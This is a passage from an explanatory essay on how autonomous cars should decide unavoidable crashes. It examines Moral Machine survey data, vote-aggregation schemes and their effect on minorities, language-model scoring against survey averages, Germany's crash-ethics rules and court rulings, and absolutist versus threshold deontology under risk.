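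The figure of 0.49 doesn't settle the case of the boy and the adult either. It combines all the age dilemmas, which set children against adults, children against elderly people, and adults against elderly people. In the random dilemmas, a lone girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than a lone adult. That suggests a much weaker preference, but the group on the other side could be almost anyone, so this figure doesn't directly compare a child with an adult.

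### What volunteers can represent

About 70% of the participants were men, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. With so many answers, the standard error for the effect of age was 0.0008, so another equally large sample of similar volunteers would probably give almost the same result. But the standard error doesn't measure how much these volunteers differ from people who would never visit such a website.

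Some evidence suggests that a more balanced sample would have given similar results. The researchers examined six characteristics, including age, gender, income and religious views, among the 492,921 users who completed an optional survey about themselves. None of the six reversed any of the nine preferences. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, the five strongest effects changed little and stayed in the same order.

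Reweighting works only if participants resemble non-participants of the same age, gender, income and education. A woman of 70 who plays an online game about car crashes may not be typical of women of 70. Awad and colleagues admit this, and suggest treating their users as a fair sample of the people most interested in driverless cars and most likely to adopt them early. Such a sample might suit a company doing market research, but a crash policy also affects pedestrians with no interest in the technology, who are a large part of the public whose views the official wants to know.

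A worldwide average also depends on how much each country counts. Awad and colleagues weighted each country by its number of users, which favoured the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. They could instead have weighted countries equally, or by population, so that China and India counted most. Among the countries with enough users for separate analysis, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. With equal weights, one respondent in the smallest sample would count as much as 4,437 in the largest. Awad and colleagues consider all three methods justifiable but open to criticism, so an official who quotes "the global preference" is relying on a debatable choice of weights, perhaps without knowing it.

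### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted each effect into a standard score, which shows how far a country is from the average country relative to the usual spread. They then used a clustering program to group countries with similar scores and identified three large clusters.

| Cluster | Countries it includes | How it differs |
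|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Closer to the other clusters' preferences on several factors than they are to each other's |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others | Much weaker preferences for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preferences for the young, people of high status, women and fit people; a weaker one for humans over pets |

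Standard scores can make small differences look large, so people in a country that scores far below average on sparing the young may still prefer to spare them. The clusters don't show that most people in Japan would choose differently from most people in Brazil.

The more a country differed from the United States in a general survey of values, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, so the boy's offence might count for less there. Awad and colleagues attribute this tolerance to living with rules that are often broken and seldom enforced. They take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable. The patterns do show that users weren't clicking at random, but they could appear even if the volunteers in every country were unusually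 young and male.

### From answers to a decision rule

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that could choose for a car, built using the Moral Machine data. The data contained 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The system was meant to act only when every technical means of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle it.

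The first step is to describe each option by a list of numbers, *x*. There were 23 of these features, including how many characters of each type were involved and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers assumed that each person has a matching list of weights, β, and scores an option by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, which gives β · *x*. People don't always choose the option with the higher score, so the model gives a probability of choosing *x* over another option *z*:

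P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap in favour of *x* grows. For each person, a program looks for the weights that make the answers she gave most probable. The researchers then average everyone's weights, and the car chooses the option that scores highest under the averaged weights.

An invented example with three voters and two features shows what this does in the case of the boy and the adult. The score for sparing the boy is the weight given to children, and the score for sparing the adult is the weight given to people who cross legally.

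| Voter | Weight for a child | Weight for crossing legally | Likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.8 | Spare the adult |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1.0 | Spare the adult |
| Cal | 2.5 | 0.3 | Spare the boy |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.7 | Spare the boy |

Two of the three voters would usually spare the adult, but the car spares the boy because Cal's weight for children is so large. This result can't be called fair on the grounds that Cal cares more, because large weights in this model only mean consistent answers. Ann would spare the adult about 62% of the time, whereas Cal would spare the boy about 99% of the time. Cal may have strong convictions about children, or he may have clicked on the child every time to finish quickly.

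With 23 weights to fit and about 14 answers per person, many different sets of weights can explain the same person's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that 14 answers may be too few. They tested the fitting step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 features, the fitted weights led to the correct collective choice in 74.6% of cases when each voter gave 30 answers, and in 88.2% when each gave 100. They point to later work that reduces this problem by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights.

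On the real data, they report an accuracy of 98.2% for choices between two options. This is how often the averaged weights gave the same answer as a simulated vote, in which the researchers drew voters at random and used each voter's fitted model to produce an answer. It doesn't measure how often the choices were morally correct, or even how often the 1.3 million people would have approved of them. If the fitted models misrepresent the voters, both sides of the comparison contain the same mistake. The result does show that averaging loses little compared with a simulated vote, and averaging is fast enough for a car to use in an emergency.

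Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that almost any reasonable voting rule will select the top-scoring option in a single averaged model of this kind. An engineer using such a model therefore doesn't have to choose between voting rules, but she still has to justify averaging the weights and her choice of features. The researchers ask whether features such as gender and profession should help determine who lives.

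Another use of the method avoids some of these problems. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, wanted help deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and had a stake in it. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A crash policy affects too many people to consult them all in this way, but a smaller group of well-informed people might still be a better source than a million visitors to a website.

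### Whether a vote can make a choice ethical

Hubert Etienne (2021), in *The dark side of the 'Moral Machine' and the fallacy of computational ethical decision-making for autonomous vehicles*, objects to using Moral Machine data to decide how cars should behave. He thinks the experiment's methods make it unfit to support ethical or legal discussion. His deeper objection is to the voting system, because he thinks computing an ethical decision by adding up preferences is a fallacy. He credits the Moral Machine with making people all over the world aware of the ethics of driverless cars, but complains that it has narrowed the subject and pushed other moral issues aside.

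Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson (2021) make a related objection in *Taking Principles Seriously*, warning AI designers against the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean deriving what ought to be done from what is the case. The fact that most people would spare the boy doesn't establish what the car should do without a moral principle. Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid method in which ethical principles determine which facts matter, and observation then establishes whether those facts hold.

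One of their principles requires, roughly, that a person's reasons for an action be consistent with a world in which everyone who has those reasons acts the same way. Suppose engineers want cars to swerve towards adults to protect children. If every car did so and children learned to run into the road for fun, the policy might no longer protect them. The engineers would therefore have to find out how children would behave, which they can't learn from clicks on the Moral Machine but might learn from a different study.

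Noothigattu and colleagues offer a possible defence of the voting system. They say that philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, and that society's view can serve as an approximation in the meantime. They don't claim that votes create moral truth. The later paper *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) likewise looks for collective choices as close as possible to an "approximate" ethical principle. The idea is plausible if people make independent mistakes and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but preserves those that most people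 share, such as a prejudice in favour of executives. One can't tell from the votes alone which kind of error they contain.

The Moral Machine's designers had already answered part of this criticism in 2018. They wrote that policymakers needn't follow public opinion and shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society prefers. In their view, officials can use the findings to see which policies they will need to explain. The designers expected a strong backlash when a car kills a child in such a dilemma, so they thought a government that gives children no special status should have its reasons ready. They also hoped governments would go on to hold inclusive public consultations.

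This is a good answer to the charge that they derived a policy from a poll, but a less convincing description of everything they did. Three of them, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, also worked on the voting system, which does more than advise officials, because it picks the victim when no programmed principle settles the case. The 2018 article also looks forward to a community deciding what is right and ensuring that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". An official can accept the data as a warning about public reaction without accepting the voting system, because the warning requires only that people's answers resemble what they would say after a real crash.

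### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested mathematically whether a system based on everybody's answers gives everybody a fair share of influence. They imagined a population of two groups, in which members of the same group have the same weights, and asked how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree.

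With two features, a person's weights can be drawn as an arrow. The weight for children determines how far it goes to the right, and the weight for crossing legally how far it goes up. Only the direction of a group's averaged arrow affects what the car does. Two groups whose arrows point the same way always agree, and two whose arrows point in opposite directions always disagree. If cases are spread evenly over all directions, groups whose arrows are *t* degrees apart disagree in a fraction *t*/180 of the cases.

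Feffer and colleagues assume that all the arrows have the same length. If the minority makes up a share *a* of the population, the average arrow lies at this angle from the majority's:

*c* = arctan( *a* sin *t* / (1 − *a* + *a* cos *t*) )

The average matches the minority's choice in a fraction *c*/*t* of the disputes. If the minority is 30% of the population and the angle *t* is 60 degrees, then *c* = arctan(0.260 / 0.850), which is about 17 degrees, and the minority wins 17/60 of the disputes, or 28%. At 120 degrees, *c* = arctan(0.260 / 0.550), which is about 25 degrees, and the minority wins 21%.

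| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. At 120 degrees, the groups would disagree in about 667 of 1,000 cases. A proportional system would let the minority win 200 of these, but averaging gives it 140.

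Averaging treats the minority better than ordinary majority rule does, because the minority would lose every dispute if the groups voted on each case separately. These results therefore don't yet amount to a tyranny of the majority. The figures also depend on the arrows being equally long, which Noothigattu and colleagues' system does not require. If the lengths could differ, a group's influence would depend on how consistently it answers as well as on its size. For example, if the minority answered more consistently and its arrow were twice as long, it would win about 46% of the disputes at 60 degrees.

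The assumption that cases are evenly spread matters even more for a car. If the only dispute on the road is the one between the boy and the adult, using the average arrow will settle it the same way every time. A minority could then lose every real dispute even if it would win 28% of a set of evenly spread hypothetical ones. An official who wants to know how a minority would fare needs to test the system on the kinds of crashes she expects.

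### When people know that their answers count

Moral Machine users had little reason to misreport their views, because no car was going to act on them. People would have more reason to do so if a government announced that a survey would set the crash policy. Feffer and colleagues therefore also treated the survey as a game in which each group reports whichever arrow brings the average closest to its true preference.

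Suppose again that the minority is 30% of the population, and that the majority's true arrow is at 0 degrees and the minority's is at 60. The minority can pull the average towards itself by exaggerating, so it reports an arrow at 90 degrees. The majority responds by exaggerating in the other direction, to about −25 degrees. The sideways pulls, 0.3 × 1 and 0.7 × 0.429, cancel out, so the average lies at 0 degrees. The majority wins every dispute, and neither group can do better by changing its report.

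Feffer and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants. The majority therefore wins every dispute whenever the game has a stable outcome, in which each group settles on one report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are too strongly opposed for their relative sizes. This happens once the angle reaches about 155 degrees with a 30% minority, or about 125 degrees with a 45% minority. The groups would then keep changing their answers in response to each other.

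They also argue informally that members of a group needn't coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Real voters would seldom know this, and they would have to exaggerate through their answers to dilemmas instead of reporting weights directly. The minority's complete defeat is therefore a limiting case. But a campaign group could still publish instructions on how to answer, and the larger side would have more people to follow them.

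Other ways of combining the answers also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. If the car instead follows the preferences of one person picked at random, a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have complained that this leaves too much to chance. A single draw for the whole fleet would let one person's preferences govern every crash, but if there were a new draw for each crash, pedestrians couldn't know what to expect.

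Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula won't reconcile people whose values really conflict, and they recommend discussion alongside voting. Their mathematics doesn't settle whether a majority is entitled to win every dispute, which is a question of legitimacy.

### Scoring language models against the average

The Moral Machine's averages have also become a standard for judging AI. In January 2026, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their sizes ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Most versions answered 10,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, and those that reason at length before answering got 5,000. Takemoto estimated the nine effects for each model in the same way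 as for people, and then measured the distance between the model's nine numbers and the human averages:

*D* = √( Σ (mⱼ − hⱼ)² )

Here mⱼ is the model's effect for factor *j* and hⱼ is the human one. Larger models tended to be closer to the human averages. The distance was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length also came closer, especially among the smaller ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

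The target here is the average answer of the Moral Machine's volunteers. Takemoto says that the volunteers came mostly from Western countries and that their average isn't a universal moral standard. But he still infers that a model has better moral judgement if its answers are closer to this average, and he suggests that larger models would be ethically more reliable in systems where safety matters. LaCroix and Luccioni's objection to treating survey answers as the truth about ethics applies directly to this inference.

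This distance measure wrongly penalizes a model for ignoring people's ages, even though Germany's ethics commission would approve of ignoring age. Such a model's effect for age would be 0 instead of 0.49, so its distance would be 0.49 even if it matched the human averages on the other eight factors. A model that matched those averages and also copied the volunteers' preference for young people would get a perfect score. Models also lose marks for treating a homeless person and an executive alike, although most people in Bigman and Gray's study wanted cars to ignore social status when the study offered that option.

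Takemoto prefers the Moral Machine to tests with a single correct answer because it records the variety of human values. But his measure compares each model with one set of averages, which hide that variety. If half of a population had an age effect of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a model with an effect of 0.5 would match the average but neither half. The distance also doesn't show whether a model's effect is larger or smaller than the human one. Models with age effects of 0.29 and 0.69 are equally far from the human figure, but the second favors sparing the young much more strongly.

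The study gives evidence that larger models more closely reproduce a known pattern of human answers. An official could use such a model to guess how internet volunteers would react to a new policy, after checking its answers against those of real people. Takemoto also suggests comparing models with regional groups, which would at least make clearer whose answers the models resemble.

### A driving agent with two teachers

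In August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues went further in *The Ethical Decision Head* and trained software to choose a manoeuvre. Their system would take over from a car's ordinary software when braking can't prevent a collision, and decide whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They converted each of 200 written scenarios into 40 numbers describing such things as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each path. They used 160 scenarios to train the system and 40 to test it.

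The system learned indirectly from people who compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethically appropriate. The researchers trained a reward model to give higher scores to the manoeuvres people preferred, and at the same time trained the driving agent to choose manoeuvres with high rewards. The learned reward had a weight of 0.7, and a fixed reward for basic safety had a weight of 0.3. Engineers often train chatbots in a similar way.

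Only two people, both recruited from a college population, supplied the preferences. Neither had formal training in utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The researchers then measured the agent's accuracy against rules they had written themselves rather than against those preferences. Under the rule they called utilitarian, the correct manoeuvre was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians, although a utilitarian would also count the passengers.

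After training on the two raters' preferences, the agent agreed with this rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That figure can't be a score on the same 40 scenarios, since 36 correct answers would make 90% and 37 would make 92.5%. Under a rule the researchers called Kantian, the correct answer was always to stay on course. The agent learned this reliably, but a program that ignored the scenario could also give the correct answer every time, and Mbrice and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the training worked.

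The researchers conclude that the agent learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it. In their account, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction even when swerving would have reduced casualties, and the agent adopted that preference. The researchers acknowledge that this finding is about two people and may not hold for others.

The agent probably failed to learn what the raters wanted. It often swerved right but never left, although by the researchers' rule left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would therefore have been right 50% of the time. A preference for inaction would make someone reluctant to swerve in either direction, so it doesn't explain the agent's behavior unless the raters had some reason to object to the left in particular. The researchers also write in a caption that the reward model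 had overfitted to "human preference noise", meaning that it had learned accidental features of the raters' answers.

The researchers could have tested whether the agent had learned the two raters' values by showing the raters new scenarios and checking how often the agent made the same choices. The 42.5% figure doesn't measure this, because it compares the agent with a rule that the raters had never accepted, so neither a high score nor this low one would show that the agent shared their values.

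## Testing whether a principle can be absolute

A system that adds up weights will trade any consideration for enough of another. If sparing an adult who is crossing legally has twice the weight of sparing a child, it outweighs sparing one child but not three. Many people believe some moral principles can't be traded like this, and call those principles absolute. But people use the word "absolute" for three different claims, so an official who hears that "never steer into someone who is crossing lawfully" is absolute should find out which one the speaker means.

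### Three meanings of "absolute"

Someone who calls a principle absolute may mean that it has no exceptions, however much people would gain by breaking it. They may instead mean that it applies to everyone, as universalists think the one true morality does, or that it is true regardless of what anyone believes or feels about it, as moral realists think some moral claims are.

Each claim can hold without the other two. Suppose some monks have vowed never to speak, even to warn a visitor about a loose stair. Their rule has no exceptions, but it binds only them, and only because they adopted it. A constructivist might think that everyone should keep promises, because everyone would accept that principle under fair conditions, but that anyone may break a promise to save a life. Her principle applies to everyone, but it has exceptions and depends on what people would agree to. A realist might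 think that a mechanic who has promised to check a car's brakes today has a duty to do so, whatever anyone believes. Only the mechanic has this duty, and she may delay the check to take an injured child to hospital.

The meanings of "absolute" are easy to confuse. An official who finds an exception to the ban on steering into lawful pedestrians hasn't shown that morality varies between societies, or that there are no moral facts. Even if realists are right that moral facts exist, they still have to show that this ban has no exceptions.

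Utilitarians and some deontologists both hold principles that allow no exceptions. But these deontologists think some kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however good the results. Philosophers call this view absolutism, and utilitarians reject it.

### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

Germany has tried to write principles of this kind for cars. The transport minister appointed a fourteen-member commission under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, and it published twenty rules in June 2017 (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The commission wanted engineers first to prevent critical situations, for instance through better sensors, brakes and roads. For crashes that happen anyway, rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property.

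Even that simple ranking seems to need exceptions. The commission noted that property damage could include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a big city's power grid, either of which might later injure people. It still adopted the rule, because engineers could implement it and it would do the most good in most accidents. People can therefore choose a rule without exceptions for practical reasons while knowing that an ideal judge would sometimes depart from it.

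Rule 9, which covers choices between people, strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids engineers "to offset victims against one another", but says general programming "to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, those who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

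A program that reduces the number of injuries seems to offset victims against one another, because it hits one person to avoid hitting several. The commission tried to reconcile the two provisions by pointing out that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in which crash. If the software lowers every road user's risk "in equal measure", it serves the interests even of the person it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

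That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a city has a million people, half of whom usually cross the road in groups and half alone. If the cars always stay on course, each person has a 4-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by one, so the cars kill four people a year on average. If the cars swerve to hit fewer people, the chance falls to 1 in a million for people who cross in groups but rises to 5 in a million for people who cross alone. Average yearly deaths fall to 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, and a utilitarian would probably approve. The commission's argument doesn't support this software, because it makes half of the city less safe.

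The argument might also support a rule that cars always spare children before adults, which the commission prohibits because it distinguishes by age. Everyone born after the rule took effect would be safer as a child and at greater risk as an adult, so the rule could serve each person's interests over a whole life. The ban on distinguishing by age must therefore rest on something other than the interests people have before anyone knows who will crash.

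The commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several once an emergency has arisen. It classified killing or seriously injuring people with automated vehicles as "wrong without exception". If the manufacturer did what one could reasonably expect to make the system safe, it is not liable for every such wrong, just as it is not liable for every death from a faulty airbag. But the commission thought a different decision might be necessary when several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is how many innocent people survive. Foot's tram driver is arguably in that position, since he will hit somebody whatever he does. The members could not agree about such cases and asked for further study.

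### The hijacked plane and human dignity

The commission cited a case about aircraft. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked plane. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Six people challenged the provision, arguing that they often flew and could be on board such a plane. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void.

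One reason was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons against this kind of danger. The other was the right to life, combined with human dignity. The Court did not treat the right to life as absolute, since the constitution lets parliament limit it by law. But any such law must respect human dignity, and the state violates people's dignity when it treats them as mere objects. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane can't leave it or control what happens to them. The Court reasoned that if the state shot the plane down, they would be "killed as a means to save others".

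The reasoning recalls Kant's ban on treating people merely as a means, but that ban fits the case badly by the test that Thomson considered. Shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if there were no passengers, so it doesn't use the passengers as a means. The Court also objected that the state would be deciding on its own whether defenceless people, whom it also has a duty to protect, should live, and this objection is more convincing.

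The Court rejected several possible exceptions. It called the idea that passengers consent to this risk by boarding a plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". It found it irrelevant that the passengers might have only minutes to live, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

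The resulting ban has no exceptions, but its scope is narrow. The Court found that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, since this would hold them responsible for what they had chosen to do. It left open whether people might have to give up their lives when an attack aims to destroy the state, and how criminal law should treat someone who ordered a plane shot down despite the ban.

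The commission admitted that the judgment was controversial but thought lawmakers should respect it. It argued that crash software is different because nobody knows in advance whom it will injure. But parliament didn't know in 2005 which passengers a pilot might shoot down, either. If such ignorance can justify the software, its defenders need to explain why it couldn't justify the Act. They could answer that the Act didn't lower everyone's risk equally, because frequent flyers would bear more of the risk, but then they would have to show that the software does lower everyone's risk equally.

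### What German law now requires

In 2021, Germany turned part of this into law when it authorised driverless cars in approved areas. The justice ministry's current text of the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to 12 May 2026. Section 1e(2) requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
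- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority.
- If it must endanger one human life or another, it must apply "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", meaning no further weighting by personal characteristics.

These conditions match rule 7 and the first part of rule 9. They include nothing about offsetting victims or protecting people who had no part in creating the risk. A manufacturer might read the duty to reduce damage as permission to hit one person instead of three, and a constitutional lawyer might reply that the 2006 judgment rules this out. Paulo and colleagues describe German regulation of moral dilemmas as still ambiguous.

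The ban on weighting by personal characteristics has an advantage over a ban on killing. Programmers can't guarantee that a car will never kill anyone, but they can leave age out of its calculations. Even so, the ban may conflict with the duty to reduce damage. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the impact has a 30% chance of killing the one who is 80 and a 10% chance of killing the one who is 30. A system that minimises expected deaths will hit the younger person because of their age. The clause forbids weighting people by age, but doesn't specify whether using age to predict their injuries counts.

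### The boy and the adult under the German rules

The German rules don't settle the case of the boy and the adult. The car may not consider their ages, and it can't reduce the number of victims, because each option endangers one person. If the ban on offsetting forbids sacrificing the adult to save the boy, it seems to forbid the reverse too. The only remaining consideration is that the boy crossed against the signal. That is something he did, not a personal feature like his age, so perhaps the car may take it into account.

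Whether it should do so depends on who counts as taking part in creating the risk, which Rule 9 doesn't define. If only the car's passengers, owner and maker count, both pedestrians are uninvolved and the rule forbids sacrificing either. If the boy also counts, because he walked into the car's path, only the adult is uninvolved and the car should stay on course. If everyone who uses a road counts, the rule protects neither pedestrian.

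On the first reading, the car will break the rule whatever it does. An absolutist could avoid this by banning only killing and treating staying on course as letting the boy die, but it is hard to believe that a car merely lets the boy die when it runs him over.

In rule 8, the commission partly conceded the gap. Choices between one life and another depend on "the actual specific situation", and nobody can program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A human driver who killed one person to save others would act unlawfully but might not be culpable. A court can judge this afterwards, but the commission doubted that engineers could turn such judgements into instructions beforehand. The commission may be right, but if engineers write no rule for this case, the car's other rules will determine what the car does, perhaps by keeping it in its lane.

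### Absolute bans and small risks

Absolute bans are also hard to apply when people don't know whether an act would break them. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Shooting him is the only way to save them. If he is causing the avalanche on purpose, he is an attacker, and many deontologists would allow shooting him. If he isn't, shooting him means intentionally killing an innocent person. If someone thinks such killing is always wrong but is 90% sure that the skier is acting on purpose, it is unclear what she should do.

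Huemer (2010) considers three answers in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Someone who accepts an absolute ban might refuse to run any risk of breaking it. A ban on killing would then forbid driving, since every trip carries some chance of killing someone. She might apply the ban only when she is certain that an act would break it, but people are almost never certain, so the ban would almost never apply. Or she might set a limit, such as 1%, and apply the ban only to acts with a higher risk. Below the limit, good enough results could justify the act.

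The limit fails for a different reason. Suppose a car can make two manoeuvres, each with a 0.8% chance of killing someone. The limit allows either one. But the chance that at least one kills somebody is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so the limit forbids making both. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if a person may do each of two things whether or not she does the other, she may do both.

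A car that judges each manoeuvre as it comes could avoid the problem, because once the first has passed without harm, the second adds only 0.8%. But engineers decide in advance for a whole fleet. The fleet described earlier makes 100 million crosswalk approaches a year, each with a 3-in-100-million chance of killing a pedestrian. Every approach is far below the limit, yet the fleet has about a 95% chance of killing at least one person in a year. If the cars slow down and the risk per approach falls to 1 in 100 million, that chance is still about 63%. To get it below 1%, the engineers would have to cut the risk per approach to about 1 in 10 billion.

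Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal justice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts would never punish anyone if they demanded absolute certainty, but if they accept some doubt, they will almost certainly punish an innocent person sooner or later. The Federal Constitutional Court also accepted some doubt. It thought officials could sometimes reliably establish that only attackers were on board a plane, and "reliably" doesn't mean with certainty.

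*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the use of a limit, arguing that it avoids the paradox if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Suppose the two manoeuvres endanger different pedestrians. Each pedestrian can object only to her own risk of 0.8%, which is within the limit, and nobody faces a risk of 1.6%, so the car may make both manoeuvres. If both endanger the same pedestrian, she can object to the pair. The limit then applies to her total risk, so the car may make either manoeuvre but not both.

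This reply handles the two manoeuvres well, and it also permits driving. A woman who encounters the fleet's cars at ten crosswalks a day for 50 years has a total risk of about 0.5%, even if she bears the whole risk of every approach. But the limit gives her little protection. If driverless cars exposed each of 80 million people to a 0.8% risk of death, about 640,000 of them would die without anyone's risk exceeding the limit. The absolute ban wouldn't apply, so only the usual comparison of benefits and harms could keep the cars off the road.

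Another reply relies on the doctrine of double effect. People may know what they intend even when they don't know what their acts will cause. An absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent could then tolerate no risk at all and still permit driving. Huemer reports Jackson and Smith's objection that people can't be certain even of their intentions, some of which may be unconscious. One could restrict the ban to conscious intentions, but Huemer points out that someone may intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent, as with the skier. The reply works better for cars, because engineers can avoid writing any instruction that aims at a death. But then the ban doesn't help with the boy and the adult, since either death would be a side effect.

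Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) suggests rethinking risk instead of rights, and distinguishes two ways of understanding risk. On one of them, an act is risky only if it could cause harm without anything abnormal happening. Two safe manoeuvres would then be safe together, because harm from either would still be abnormal. But engineers who expect their fleet to kill three people a year can hardly call those deaths abnormal.

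Whether a risk exceeds the limit also depends on how people describe it. An engineer could describe the two manoeuvres as one 1.6% chance of killing somebody, which is above the limit, or as two 0.8% chances of killing particular people, which are below it. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring possibilities below a certain probability seriously damages a person's ability to decide rationally.

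### Duties that can give way

Deontologists don't have to be absolutists. In his 1930 book *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and not injure anyone. Each always counts for something, but another duty may outweigh it. Ross thought the duty not to injure people was generally stricter than the duty to help them, but he offered no complete ranking or formula, so people have to judge each case as a whole. Small risks pose no special problem for his view, since a small chance of injuring someone can be a small reason against an act.

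A programmer could give each duty a weight and have the car add up the weights, as in Evans and colleagues' formula, where the car swerves if the weight assigned to the boy is greater than 1.6. But Ross would deny that one set of weights suits every case. To follow him more closely, the programmer would have to train the software on many cases that thoughtful people had judged, then check that its verdicts on new cases matched theirs.

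Threshold deontologists treat a ban as firm until obeying it would lead to too much harm. Their threshold depends on how much is at stake, while the 1% limit depends on how likely an act is to break the ban. Suppose cars may never steer into someone who is crossing lawfully unless this saves at least ten people. A car would then stay on course if one boy were in the road, but would swerve into the lawful pedestrian to save thirty. Critics object that there is no morally important difference between nine people and ten. Defenders can answer that speed limits and voting ages also draw sharp lines in somewhat arbitrary places.

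The programmer would also have to decide how to apply the threshold of ten. If twelve boys are in the road and each has an 80% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 9.6, and she has to decide whether that meets the threshold. She also has to decide whether the threshold applies to each crash separately or to the policy for all crashes. Suppose that in each of twenty crashes, a car can save five boys by killing one adult. If the threshold applies to each crash separately, the cars never swerve, so a hundred boys die and the twenty adults live.

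### Ranked rules in code

Engineers can also rank rules, so that a lower rule matters only when the higher ones leave a choice. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this in software agents that learn by trial and error, using 98 problems modelled on the trolley problem and set in small simulated worlds. An agent earns rewards for reaching a goal and gets a separate moral score based on a ranked list of norms.

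In one problem, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills him and saves the five. One norm forbids harming people by personal actions such as pushing, and the other forbids harm in general. Each norm gives a mark between 0 and 1. For general harm, the mark is 1 minus a fifth of the expected number of deaths. The moral score is a weighted average of the marks. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight comes from the ones below it:

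wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference in a mark that the designers care about. If β is 0.01, the higher of two norms has a weight of (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. With two norms, the formula gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
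| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

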